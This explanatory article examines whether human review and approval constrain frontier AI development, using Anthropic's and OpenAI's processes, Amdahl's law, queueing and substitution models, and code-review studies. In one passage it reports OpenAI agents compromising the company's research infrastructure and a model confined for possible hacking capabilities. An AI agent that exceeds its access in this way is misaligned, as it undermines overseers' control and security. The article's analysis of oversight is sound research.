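# Human review and approval as a limit on the speed of AI development

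## Where people review and approve work in frontier AI development

In AI development, human review means that a person examines a code change, an experiment, a result or a whole model before anyone relies on it. Approval means that someone with the authority to do so decides that work may proceed. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI systems, do both at many points. Their own systems now write much of the code and run many of the experiments that people have to examine, which puts review and approval under pressure. In June 2026 Anthropic, the frontier developer that makes the Claude models, warned that human review could become the bottleneck to AI development as a whole.

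A model is the trained system, in effect a very large table of numbers used to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. A training run is the computation that sets those numbers, and it can occupy thousands of specialised processors for weeks. Developers call this processing power compute. Much of today's training uses reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks, a scoring procedure grades the attempts, and the training adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers measure a model's capabilities with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed way of scoring them.

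### From an idea to a released model

Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) noted in *When AI Builds AI*, after an expert workshop at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, that nobody had yet produced a widely accepted picture of what AI research and development consists of. The steps overlap, and researchers go back and repeat them. Still, a single improvement, such as a new way of training a model to do long calculations, has to go through a recognisable sequence of stages.

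According to Toner and colleagues, research scientists choose which ideas to pursue and how to divide compute among them, while research engineers mostly write code, monitor experiments and fix bugs. Colleagues may criticise a proposal, but in practice it is approved when it is given compute and somebody's time, and until then it waits. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the essay that contains the June warning, reports that the company's staff, with capable models at hand, now come up with far more ideas and tools than the company has the capacity to pursue.

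The next step is writing the code. At Anthropic, a coding agent usually does this. A coding agent is an AI system that writes, runs and corrects code over many steps without a person directing each one. Engineers then merge the change, which means they accept it into the shared codebase. In *How the Claude Code team does code review*, Wang (2026) follows a change through this process on the team that builds Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent. First, Claude runs the tests and a second agent reads the change afresh. Once the author formally proposes the change (a "pull request"), automated tests run again, several agents look for bugs while others vote on whether each suspected bug is real, and a separate review checks for security flaws. An unresolved finding from either the bug review or the security review blocks the merge. A classifier then sorts the change by risk and determines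 whether it needs approval from two people, one or none, though changes to some parts of the codebase always require a person's approval.

The team aims to merge most changes with at most one human involved, who may be the author. This arrangement is recent. ITPro's *Anthropic says ‘code review has become a bottleneck’* reported that Anthropic still described approval as "a human call" in March 2026, when it was launching a review tool for customers. Wang was writing about a product, the command-line tool and its desktop, web and mobile apps, so the account doesn't show how Anthropic reviews the code that trains its models. While a change waits for review, any work that builds on it has to wait too, although the engineer can usually work on something else.

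Once the code is ready, the researcher tests the idea in a small experiment, because a full training run is too expensive to use on an untested idea. Agents can launch and monitor the experiment, but they often need help. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that, over the previous six months, more than half of successful agent tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range had involved at least one human intervention. When an agent goes wrong, it waits for the researcher to step in. The experiment may also have to wait for processors, a delay that reviewers can't shorten.

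Then someone has to decide whether the result is real and whether it would hold in a much larger model. This decision is easy to get wrong. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic's researchers gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the agents designed every experiment. The agents scored very well, but the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. If the idea had been a candidate for the next Claude, avoiding an expensive mistake would have depended on a person judging whether to trust the good score.

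If the judgement is favourable, the idea goes into a large training run. OpenAI described this as the goal of much of its research, and said that people decide whether to scale a system up and that a failure at any earlier stage can hold up the whole loop. Stopping work at this point affects a great deal of hardware. On 20 July 2026, after discovering that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down the container service that provided software environments for training. Computing for reinforcement learning (RL) fell sharply, and the company paused RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. On 7 August, it confined a model called Astra to higher-security environments after early evidence that the model might have critical hacking capabilities. Over the following week, the number of processors assigned to Astra-class work fell by a further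 59.2 percent, while the number assigned to other models rose by 17.2 percent, enough to offset about 85 percent of the decline in the RL workloads that OpenAI analysed.

The Astra restriction came from a safety framework, a company's own rules about which dangerous capabilities it tests for and which safeguards it must have in place when a model shows them. OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework, and Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy. Such rules create gates, points where work must wait until a stated condition is met. OpenAI now asks for evidence of acceptable behaviour throughout training, so safety testing is not just a single gate at the end. The company's staff do the testing, sometimes with outsiders, and the company approves the outcome.

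Outside reviewers sometimes have no power to approve the work they review. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, examined Anthropic's assessment of the risks from automated research, which covered models as they stood on 15 July. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from those models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, sixteen weeks later. A finding published that late cannot have delayed the models it concerns, though it can influence the next decision.

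Companies' own staff often use a new model before the public sees it, and Toner and colleagues found this internal deployment to be common practice among frontier developers. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR learned of three unreleased Anthropic models that had finished training between July and October 2026 and were already helping the company's researchers. Developers can therefore use a model to build its successor before releasing it to the public. Permission for internal use affects the speed of development more than permission to sell does, and it is harder for outsiders to see. OpenAI said that people decide whether to "scale, pause, or deploy systems", but did not name the person or committee who signs off, and Anthropic's essay is no more specific.

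Approval for public release comes last. A delay at this stage keeps customers and outside researchers who want to test the model waiting, and the company forgoes revenue. The delay affects the company's own research much less.

### Direction, checking and authorisation

People do three different jobs in this process, which are often grouped together as "humans in the loop". They set direction when they choose a problem or allocate compute. They check work when they read code, steer an agent or ask whether a result is real. They authorise the next step when they approve a code change, the start of a run or the release of a model.

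As AI systems improve, the human jobs of doing, reviewing and approving work do not shrink at the same pace. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), from the research organisation Epoch AI, proposes a list of over sixty tasks in AI development and a scale from 0 to 5 for how far AI has automated each. At level 2, a person mostly drives the task and reviews everything. At level 4, the AI system completes most of the task from a general request, and a person supervises, corrects the course and approves the output. Level 5 is the only level at which the person has little or no role. A researcher may therefore have stopped doing a task, and stopped reading most of what the agents produce, but still decide whether to approve the output.

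People can have the power to approve or block a change without carefully checking it. Anthropic's customers told the company that many pull requests "get skims rather than deep reads", but the approval counts the same either way. The Claude Code team has separated checking from human approval further, since an AI reviewer can block a merge and a classifier can exempt a change from human approval.

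Checking, approval and direction also affect development in different ways. Checking takes time roughly in proportion to the amount of work, so a large increase in code strains reviewers. An approval may take a minute to give but still delay a training run for weeks if the approver wants evidence first. Poor direction may cause no queue, but it wastes compute on experiments that nobody needed. Faster code reading would therefore do little for a company that lacks good judgement about what to try. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who summarised one of METR's conclusions as being that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

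### What Anthropic claimed in June 2026

Marina Favaro and Jack Clark published the essay *When AI builds itself* for Anthropic on 4 June 2026. It is mainly about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train more capable successors, in its full form without human involvement. Clark told Axios that the company wanted to give people "a sense of what's coming" (*Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors*). The essay discusses review in only a few sentences, in two places.

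Favaro and Clark argued that when AI-written code becomes as good as human code, people at Anthropic will stop writing code and only review it. If people can't review code as quickly as Claude generates it, they wrote, "human review will become the bottleneck to AI development". Their prediction concerns AI development, which is much broader than software engineering at one firm. The condition was plausible, because many of Anthropic's staff thought Claude's code was already roughly as good as their own, and Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged.

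The other passage comes later, in a scenario where AI does most of the work but people still choose directions and judge results. There, Favaro and Clark reported that human code review had already become "a new bottleneck" as more code moved around the organisation. They offered this as one sign of Amdahl's law, the rule that the parts of a process which have not sped up limit the pace of the whole. They called review "a" bottleneck inside Anthropic in June, but "the" bottleneck to AI development only in the conditional forecast. Press accounts blurred this distinction. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, for example, said that human code review "has become the constraint". Favaro and Clark named other possible bottlenecks, including chips, electricity and the models' lack of research judgement. In the same essay, they gave conditional support to a pause in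 frontier development.

Anthropic is well placed to know how long its engineers wait for a review, but it also had commercial reasons to report a bottleneck. It was preparing to go public (Fortune, 2026), and it had already said that "code review has become a bottleneck" when launching a review tool that costs 15 to 25 dollars per review. These interests do not make the report false. However, Favaro and Clark gave no waiting times and did not say whether the queue delayed training code, product code or both.

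That omission is important because a bottleneck in one department does not necessarily limit a company's progress in capabilities. A long queue for changes to a mobile app delays the app, but the next training run can still start on time unless it needs those changes. A queue can also grow while a company is speeding up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score per model. Since October 2025, that score had grown about 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The period includes the months in which Anthropic said that its reviewers had become a bottleneck.

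METR also saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would prevent further progress over the next twelve months. It was not confident in that conclusion, and its understanding of the possible obstacles had changed several times during the work, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning. The index also favors tasks that are easy to verify. The main limitation is that a doubled pace does not show that review caused no delay, since progress might have been even faster with quicker review. Still, the figures make it hard to argue that slow code review had stopped Anthropic's progress.

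There are three separate questions about human review: whether it is slow, whether it sets the overall pace of development, and whether it should. A given team can answer the first by measuring waiting times and reviewers' hours. Review sets the overall pace, making it the binding constraint on development, only if faster review would bring more capable models sooner with everything else unchanged. A developer that found review was not slowing development could still decide that review should slow it.

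## How one slow step limits a whole process

When one step of a process becomes much faster, the unchanged steps take up a larger share of the total time. Engineers and economists have simple models of this effect. The models differ on how much slow human review could limit a developer whose coding agents keep improving, mostly because they hold different things fixed.

### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law, which Anthropic applied to its own code review, comes from an argument that the computer architect Gene Amdahl made in 1967. Engineers now write it as a formula:

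S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here S is the speed-up of the whole process, meaning the old total time divided by the new one. The improved part originally took a share p of the total time and is now s times faster, so it takes p/s of the original total. Everything else still takes 1 − p.

A hypothetical research project needs 100 hours of work: 60 for writing code, 15 for running experiments, 15 for review and 10 for decisions. If a coding agent makes writing the code ten times faster, p is 0.6 and s is 10.

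| | Before | Writing 10 times faster | Writing takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 60 hours | 6 hours | 0 hours |
| Running experiments | 15 hours | 15 hours | 15 hours |
| Review | 15 hours | 15 hours | 15 hours |
| Decisions | 10 hours | 10 hours | 10 hours |
| Total | 100 hours | 46 hours | 40 hours |
| Speed-up | 1 | 2.17 | 2.5 |
| Review's share of the total | 15% | 33% | 38% |

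Writing code ten times as fast makes the project only a little more than twice as fast. Review's share of the total time more than doubles, although the reviewers work at the same speed as before. Even if an agent wrote code instantly, the project would be only 2.5 times as fast, because 40 hours of other work would remain.

This affects what the company should speed up next. Doubling the writing speed again would save 3 of the 46 hours, whereas doubling the speed of either review or the experiments would save 7.5. Because the steps follow one another, each adds to the total, and eliminating review altogether would still leave 31 hours of work. Review is a binding constraint in the strict sense only if speeding up the other steps would save no time, which is never true in Amdahl's formula.

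According to Anthropic, the bottleneck in computer security has already moved from finding software vulnerabilities to patching them. This happened after the model Claude Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in the first weeks of the company's Project Glasswing.

Amdahl's calculation assumes a fixed amount of work, but people with faster tools often take on more. John Gustafson raised this objection in 1988, and his method can give a much larger gain. Suppose the team keeps writing for 60 hours and produces ten times as much code, while experiments, review and decisions still take 40 hours. The same output would have taken 640 hours with the old tools instead of 100, so the speed-up is 6.4. But review won't stay at 15 hours when there is ten times as much code to read. If all the other steps grow with the code, the work takes 460 hours instead of 1,000, and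 the speed-up is back at 2.17.

The amount of code is growing. GitHub, where much of the world's software is built, received about one billion commits (saved sets of code changes) in 2025. Anthropic noted that by mid-2026 GitHub was receiving 275 million a week, a pace of roughly 14 billion a year.

### Review as a queue

Agents can go on writing while people review, so the rate at which changes arrive matters as well as the hours that each one takes. The simplest model treats review as a queue with a single reviewer. Changes arrive at random, some take longer to review than others, and the reviewer handles them in order. In the long run, the average time that a change spends in the system, including both the wait and the review itself, is

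mean time = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

where capacity is the number of changes that the reviewer can handle in a day and arrivals is the average number that come in.

If reviewers can handle 10 changes a day and 5 arrive, a change spends an average of 0.2 days in the system. At 9 arrivals a day it spends 1 day there, and at 9.9 it spends 10 days. Review takes an average of 0.1 days at all three arrival rates, so almost all of the 10 days is spent waiting. Above 10 arrivals a day, the backlog grows without limit. At 12 a day, it grows by about 60 changes a month.

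By Little's law, a general result in queueing theory, the average number of items in a system equals the arrival rate multiplied by the average time each item spends there. If 5, 9 or 9.9 changes arrive a day and spend an average of 0.2, 1 or 10 days in the system, respectively, the system holds an average of 1, 9 or 99 changes.

Reports of long waits are hard to interpret because the wait grows steeply near full capacity. If reviewers can handle 10 changes a day, raising arrivals by ten percent, from 9 to 9.9 a day, lengthens the average time from 1 day to 10. Raising capacity by ten percent, to 11 changes a day, then cuts it to about 0.9 days. A company with a long review queue may therefore be only slightly short of reviewers.

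A long wait doesn't necessarily reduce output. When 9.9 changes a day join the queue, 9.9 a day still leave it, so the company merges as much code as it would with no wait. The delay does harm when one change depends on another. Ten independent changes can wait at the same time, but if each has to wait for the one before, ten-day reviews add up to 100 days.

Real teams have several reviewers and uneven workloads. *How AI Changes DevOps Performance* (2026), a simulation of software delivery, includes a team with two reviewers and compares its waiting times with a standard approximation that accounts for irregular arrivals and review times. Irregularity lengthens waits even when the average load stays the same. Agents that submit a night's work all at once in the morning would therefore cause longer queues than agents that submit the same number of changes evenly through the day.

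AI assistance can make tasks wait longer even when it reduces the average time people spend on each one. *Queue & AI* (2026) finds that this happens under some conditions in a model where an AI system drafts an answer and a person checks it. In an invented example, a team receives a task every two hours on average and spends exactly one hour on each, so a task waits an average of 30 minutes before anyone starts on it. With AI, nine in ten tasks take half an hour to check, but one in ten has a bad answer that takes five hours to fix. The average time per task falls to 57 minutes, but the average wait rises to 78 minutes because other tasks get stuck behind the bad answers.

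When reviewers miss errors, the faulty work comes back and adds to their load. *Queue & AI* treats this rework as an extra stream of arrivals. Suppose that 8 new changes a day reach a reviewer who can handle 10. If none of them returns, each takes half a day to get through review. If a fifth of all reviewed changes return for another pass, total arrivals reach 10 a day and the queue never stabilizes. A reviewer who skims to keep up may end up with more to review.

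A company can protect its reviewers by capping how much they take on. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a proposal for governing AI output in fields where errors are costly, includes a proof that such a cap limits the reviewers' workload but not the backlog. If reviewers have 40 hours a week and submissions need 50, the reviewers still have time to read properly, but the backlog grows by 10 hours a week. After twelve weeks, a new submission waits three weeks. To shorten the queue, the company would need to reduce submissions, add capacity or have people read only a sample.

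### How far AI work can replace human work

Amdahl's law and the queue model both treat review as a job whose speed is given. A company could also put more AI labour into the whole process and use it to make up for a shortage of people. Economists describe this kind of substitution with a production function, a formula that turns amounts of inputs into an amount of output. A common choice has a constant elasticity of substitution (CES):

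Y = (a·H^r + (1 − a)·M^r)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

Y is research output, H is human labour, M is AI labour and a is the weight on human labour. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. If human labour becomes 1 percent more expensive relative to AI labour, a company that minimises its costs raises its ratio of AI to human labour by σ percent. Lorries and drivers have a low elasticity because extra lorries are of little use without drivers, while two makes of lorry have a high elasticity because either can do the other's work.

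If H and M both start at 1, output Y also starts at 1. If only AI labour then grows, an elasticity of 0.5 and a human weight of 0.3 give Y = 1/(0.3 + 0.7/M), which is Amdahl's formula with p = 0.7. Output can then rise to at most 1/0.3, or about 3.33 times its starting level, however much AI labour is added. With an elasticity above 1 there is no such ceiling, because enough AI labour can make up for any shortage of people.

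| Elasticity (human weight 0.3) | Output with 10 times the AI labour | With 100 times | With unlimited AI labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.8 | 4.3 | 13.5 | 123 |
| 1 | 5.0 | 25 | no ceiling |
| 2 | 6.3 | 53 | no ceiling |

The human weight differs from the share of tasks that people do. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models AI research as a large set of tasks, some of which only people can perform. As AI takes over the other tasks, researchers move to the ones that remain. If 30 percent of tasks are human-only and the elasticity between tasks is 0.5, unlimited AI labour can raise output about 11 times, compared with 3.33 times if researchers did not move. As AI learns to do more, this ceiling rises, reaching about 44 times when only 15 percent of tasks are human-only.

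Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, found that how much AI speeds up research in any field depends mainly on the share of tasks it performs, its productivity at them and the strength of the bottlenecks. In a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) model, the strength of the bottlenecks depends on how easily some tasks can substitute for others. Other economists expect bottlenecks to be strong across the economy. Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, called the slow tasks "weak links" and argued that growth will accelerate only after AI has automated the vast majority of them. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), a preliminary study of major US sectors, Charles Jones and Tonetti estimated that machines' productivity at a given task has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than workers', but this has not produced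 runaway economic growth.

### Evidence on the elasticity in AI research

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They examined how the companies' ratio of compute to staff changed as compute became much cheaper relative to wages. Their estimate was 2.58, which would make compute and labour good substitutes.

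Whitfill and Wu then repeated the estimate, replacing raw compute with the number of experiments a company could run near the scale of its largest models, because a realistic test of an idea takes more compute as models grow. The estimated elasticity was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one was statistically indistinguishable from zero. At an elasticity of zero, extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

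These results support opposite conclusions, and the data are too limited to decide between them. The data consist of only 27 observations, one per company per year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute for every observation, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. An error in that ratio would matter little if the true ratio stayed constant, but they acknowledged that if it changed over time, the estimate based on large experiments could be badly wrong.

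Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, judged the findings inconclusive. They also cited an estimate that experiments took 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs took 10 percent. This estimate is hard to reconcile with a ratio of one to three, though the two figures may measure different things.

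Even a precise estimate of this elasticity would not show how far AI can replace human reviewers. Whitfill and Wu measured substitution between compute and labour and assumed that AI contributed no research labour during those years, so their data contain no information about how well AI labour replaces human labour.

Tadepalli had to borrow an elasticity of substitution of 0.61 from a model of the economic effects of AI automation, and allowed for anything between 0 and 0.83. Such estimates are based on substitution between labour and capital in whole economies. The range is too wide to predict a maximum gain. If only humans can do 30 percent of tasks, Tadepalli's formula gives a maximum of 3.3 times at an elasticity of zero, about 22 times at 0.61 and nearly 1,200 times at 0.83.

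In Tadepalli's simulations, human-only tasks were the tighter long-run limit in 20 percent of cases. In the rest, the tighter limit was how quickly AI systems became able to do more research with the same compute. The simulations fit approval poorly because they assume that AI takes over tasks in order of how long they take a person, shortest first. A company may keep even the quickest approval as a human job because it wants a person to be responsible for it.

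### Dividing and combining the work

Extra workers, human or artificial, help only if they have separate work to do and their results can be combined. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, a report for Epoch AI, Trammell (2026) argued that economists had left these requirements out of their models. Unlike a second identical factory, which doubles the number of cars made, a second research team adds nothing if it discovers the same algorithm as the first. The usual growth models allow for some duplication, but in these models enough researchers can still make progress at any speed.

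Trammell's counterexample is doubling the productivity of a robot factory. No number of engineers could do this in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over. He therefore added another input, "parallelization technology", which is the means of dividing, carrying out, coordinating and integrating research. Whichever is scarcer, this technology or the raw supply of researchers and other resources, strictly limits effective research effort, so another million agents add nothing if coordination is lacking.

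Many experiments must wait for the results of earlier ones. More chips let a company run more experiments at the same time, but only technical advances such as faster chips shorten a sequence of dependent experiments. If ten experiments each take three days and each needs the previous result, the sequence takes 30 days whether the company uses ten agents or ten thousand. A one-day human review between experiments would add nine days that extra agents could not eliminate.

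Agents also have to avoid duplicating work, learn from one another's results and combine them. Trammell expected this to be easier for AI systems than for people, because new copies can start with the same knowledge and share code and experiment logs immediately. He gave Anthropic's agent teams, which coordinate several agents on a project, as an example of technology that helps agents work in parallel. Automation could therefore allow a large one-time increase in the number of researchers who can usefully work together, but that number would still be limited at any given time.

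The long-run effect depends on how quickly the limit rises. If coordination improves at least as fast as the supply of research effort grows, the limit doesn't change the usual forecasts. If coordination improves more slowly than that but still faster than the technology under study, progress keeps accelerating, though less sharply. In the least favourable case Trammell considered, automation may raise the growth rate of technology without making progress accelerate indefinitely.

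Trammell acknowledged that researchers have barely studied which case applies, and he thought a lack of research inputs had usually been the more important limit in the past. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, were more optimistic about working around such obstacles. They expected limits on experiments and training time to slow AI progress, but noted that better algorithms have historically made experiments and training runs more efficient. If that continues, each step in a sequence could keep getting shorter.

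The limit Trammell describes concerns research that AI has already automated, so it could remain even after a company removed every human reviewer. For now, reviewers do some of the integration, since they can notice when a change conflicts with another team's work. A growing review queue may therefore mean that agents are producing overlapping or incompatible changes. In that case, dividing the work better would help more than adding reviewers.

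### Tests for a binding constraint

The most direct test of whether review limits output is to add reviewers and see whether output rises. A company could give some teams, chosen at random, more reviewer time and leave everything else unchanged. Counting merged changes would not be enough, because extra reviewers will almost certainly increase that number where there is a growing backlog. The company would also need to measure whether the teams complete more useful experiments or improve their models sooner.

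Cunningham and colleagues suggested similar trials with random amounts of labour and experimental compute, but conceded that they would be expensive. A cheaper option was to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. A company could also ask about twice the reviewing time.

Spending is a rougher guide to how much an input limits research. When a company minimises its costs, the last dollar it spends on each input adds the same amount of research. Cunningham and colleagues showed that, under this condition, an input's share of spending equals the percentage by which research effort rises when the input grows by 1 percent. If review took 5 percent of the research budget, then 10 percent more review would raise research effort by about 0.5 percent. The rule fails when a company can't buy as much of an input as it wants. People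 who know a codebase well enough to review it are hard to hire quickly, so a company could spend little on review and still have a serious shortage of reviewers.

Queues are easier to measure. A backlog that keeps growing shows that changes arrive faster than reviewers can handle them, while a long but stable one shows only that each change has to wait. But a queue may be stable because reviewers are reading less carefully or engineers are holding back changes they expect to be delayed. The company would also have to track how long reviewers spend on each change and how many faults turn up after merging.

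If review sets the pace, other inputs should have spare capacity. Processors might sit idle because nobody has approved the code for the next experiment. Busy processors are weaker evidence that review isn't the limit, since companies rarely leave expensive hardware unused. For example, OpenAI assigned more processors to other models when it restricted its work on Astra. Similarly, processors that would have run a delayed experiment can run a less promising one in the meantime. The loss from slow review is then the difference in value between the two experiments, which records of processor use won't show.

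## Human code review when AI writes most of the code

Code review leaves better records than most other human checks on AI development. Tools such as GitHub store who proposed and reviewed each change, what the reviewers said, and when the team merged it. Researchers have used these records to study what happens when agents produce far more code than people used to. Most of the evidence comes from ordinary software companies and open-source projects, because frontier developers have published little about how they review their code.

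### Reading a change

A pull request shows reviewers which lines were added and removed, but they have to work out what the change should do, whether it does that, and what other code depends on the altered lines. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) describes review as fundamentally an effort to understand, and cites a 2013 study in which reviewers named understanding the change as their main difficulty.

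Bodkin and colleagues illustrated the problem with an invented research team whose program tries many ways of training a model, scores the results and automatically passes the best version to other teams. Agents wrote about 70 percent of the program, a reviewer approved every change, and all the tests passed. The team's leader believes that the program ignores training runs that stopped early. In fact, it fills in their missing scores with the median of the completed runs, so a failed run can rank first. Each line of such a program can look reasonable, so to find the fault a reviewer has to think to ask what happens to an unfinished run and then trace the answer through the code.

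A company can produce code faster by running more agents at once, but each reviewer still has to understand one change at a time. The reviewer may also be the first person to try to understand an agent's code, whereas a human author already understands their own code before the review begins.

Gəruslu (2026) argued in *Human Oversight and Overload* that AI mainly speeds up generation, while human capacity still limits checking, and that checking takes disproportionately more effort as requests become larger and vaguer. An engineer can quickly check a test for one function, but a request for the complete backend of an online shop produces many files that have to work together. The argument is plausible but thinly supported, because seven of its eight sources are blogs, LinkedIn posts and similar material.

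In one of five interviews for *When Review Alone No Longer Scales* (Stolze and Strässle, 2026), a software architect estimated that reviewing an AI-written implementation by hand took three to four times as long as generating it. This ratio shows how the architect's time is now divided and doesn't mean that reading has become slower. The architect also said that some code needs closer reading than other code. A short-lived prototype may not need anyone to understand each line, but a change to the structure of a live database requires the reviewer to understand every statement precisely.

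### How much more code there is to read

In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the lines that Anthropic merged into its production code, up from the low single digits before February 2025, when the company released a preview of Claude Code. Anthropic considers the figure conservative because its method misses some of Claude's work, and the remaining lines include output from other automatic tools. Its leaders have put the share at 90 percent or more when they include scripts and experimental code.

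In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic warned that this is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. In March 2026, 130 members of its research teams estimated how much they produced with the model Mythos Preview compared with what they would have produced without AI. The median estimate was about four times as much, which Anthropic also thought was somewhat too high.

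Even when the number of lines exaggerates the value of the work, it matters to reviewers, because longer changes take more time to read. If an engineer spent half an hour a day reviewing colleagues' code in 2024, eight times as much code would take four hours at the same reading speed. Hiring more engineers wouldn't solve the problem if each new engineer also merged eight times as much code. To avoid spending much more of the day on review, engineers would have to read faster, leave some code unread or rely on something else to check it, such as the automated reviewer that Anthropic now runs on every proposed change.

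Other projects have grown less. Bodkin and colleagues found that the median regular contributor to prominent open-source AI projects submitted 183 percent more code in the second quarter of 2026 than in the first quarter of 2024.

### How much of the extra code gets through

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a business-software company with several hundred engineers. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told them to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

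The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. The median change also grew from 35 to 61 lines, so developers did not achieve this by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The share of pull requests that the company merged fell from 91 to 85 percent, which He and colleagues regarded as essentially flat. An unmerged change may have been rejected or abandoned, or may still be waiting.

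AI tools may not have caused the whole increase. He and colleagues estimated the tools' effect by comparing the change in each developer's output after starting to use AI with the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate was that AI use at the April 2026 level raised a developer's output by 46 percent. Two stricter methods gave average effects of about 14 and 18 percent, neither statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level. The researchers thought these methods understated a gain that grows with use. The size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to adopt the tools and how heavily to use them. The company also paid for AI tools without usage limits, so the researchers treated the results as closer to an upper bound than to an industry average.

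Pull requests can increase without much increase in finished software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same calendar week one year earlier, and compared what the two did next. Using developers from the earlier year avoided a comparison group in which many people were already using AI privately.

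The table shows the estimated effect of adopting three generations of tools together: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone until they finish a task.

| Measure of activity | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

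Commits rose by 180 percent, but releases, the packaged versions a project publishes, rose by only 30 percent. Demirer and colleagues attributed the difference to human bottlenecks at later stages, including pull request review. They calculated that this pattern would result from an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, which is low enough to cap the total gain.

The data fit this explanation, but they do not isolate the effect of review. The steepest drop is from lines of code to commits, before a colleague would normally see the work. The gap between pull requests and releases reflects testing and decisions about what to publish and when, as well as review. If a project keeps releasing monthly but puts more into each version, the number of releases won't reflect the extra work. None of the six measures counts merged changes, which would show how much code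 passed review. The elasticity isn't independent evidence either, because the researchers inferred it from the same shrinking gains it is supposed to explain.

Users may be part of the constraint. Demirer and colleagues also examined the Apple App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge, a site for downloading software. The number of new apps rose overall but changed little on SourceForge. Total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase on any of the four. The new apps may be poor, or people may need time to find them, and faster code review would fix neither problem. These results are weak evidence about an AI company's internal software, where the users are its own researchers and a useful tool can spread in a day.

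### What reviewers did with twice the work

At the company that doubled its output, more developers were also contributing code, so the total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level. The number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many changes to review, and the changes were larger.

He and colleagues found that the share of pull requests with at least one human review fell from 89 to 68 percent. The share with a reviewer comment fell from about 39 to 21 percent, while the share reviewed by AI rose from about 19 to 84 percent. Combining these shares with the growth in volume gives a rough estimate of how the additional pull requests were reviewed.

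| For every 100 pull requests in early 2025 | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| A person reviewed and commented | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved without comment | 50 | 145 |
| No person reviewed | 11 | 100 |
| An AI system reviewed (overlaps with the rows above) | 19 | 260 |

People commented on about two-thirds more changes than before, roughly in line with the growth in the number of reviewers. The median reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. This would fit each reviewer having a fixed capacity for careful reading and handling everything else more quickly. An approval without comment can also follow a careful reading that found no problems, but that seems unlikely to explain the whole increase.

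Human review also took longer after developers adopted AI, with the average review time for their changes rising by about 12 percent. A separate comparison looked at changes by the same author in the same month and adjusted for size. Changes that the company had labelled as AI-written took about 20 percent longer to go from the first human review to being merged or closed. This second measure excludes any wait before the first review and any changes that no person reviewed, so it could show a modest delay even if some changes had waited for weeks and others had skipped human review altogether.

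He and colleagues looked for signs that worse code was getting through. The share of pull requests that undid earlier ones fell slightly. In the two weeks after merging an AI-written change, authors were no more likely to open a bug fix in the same part of the code than to open a new feature. These findings suggest that quality did not suddenly collapse, but the measures are crude. They miss service failures, undiscovered security flaws and code that will be hard to maintain. Safer changes may also have been more likely to be labelled as AI-written.

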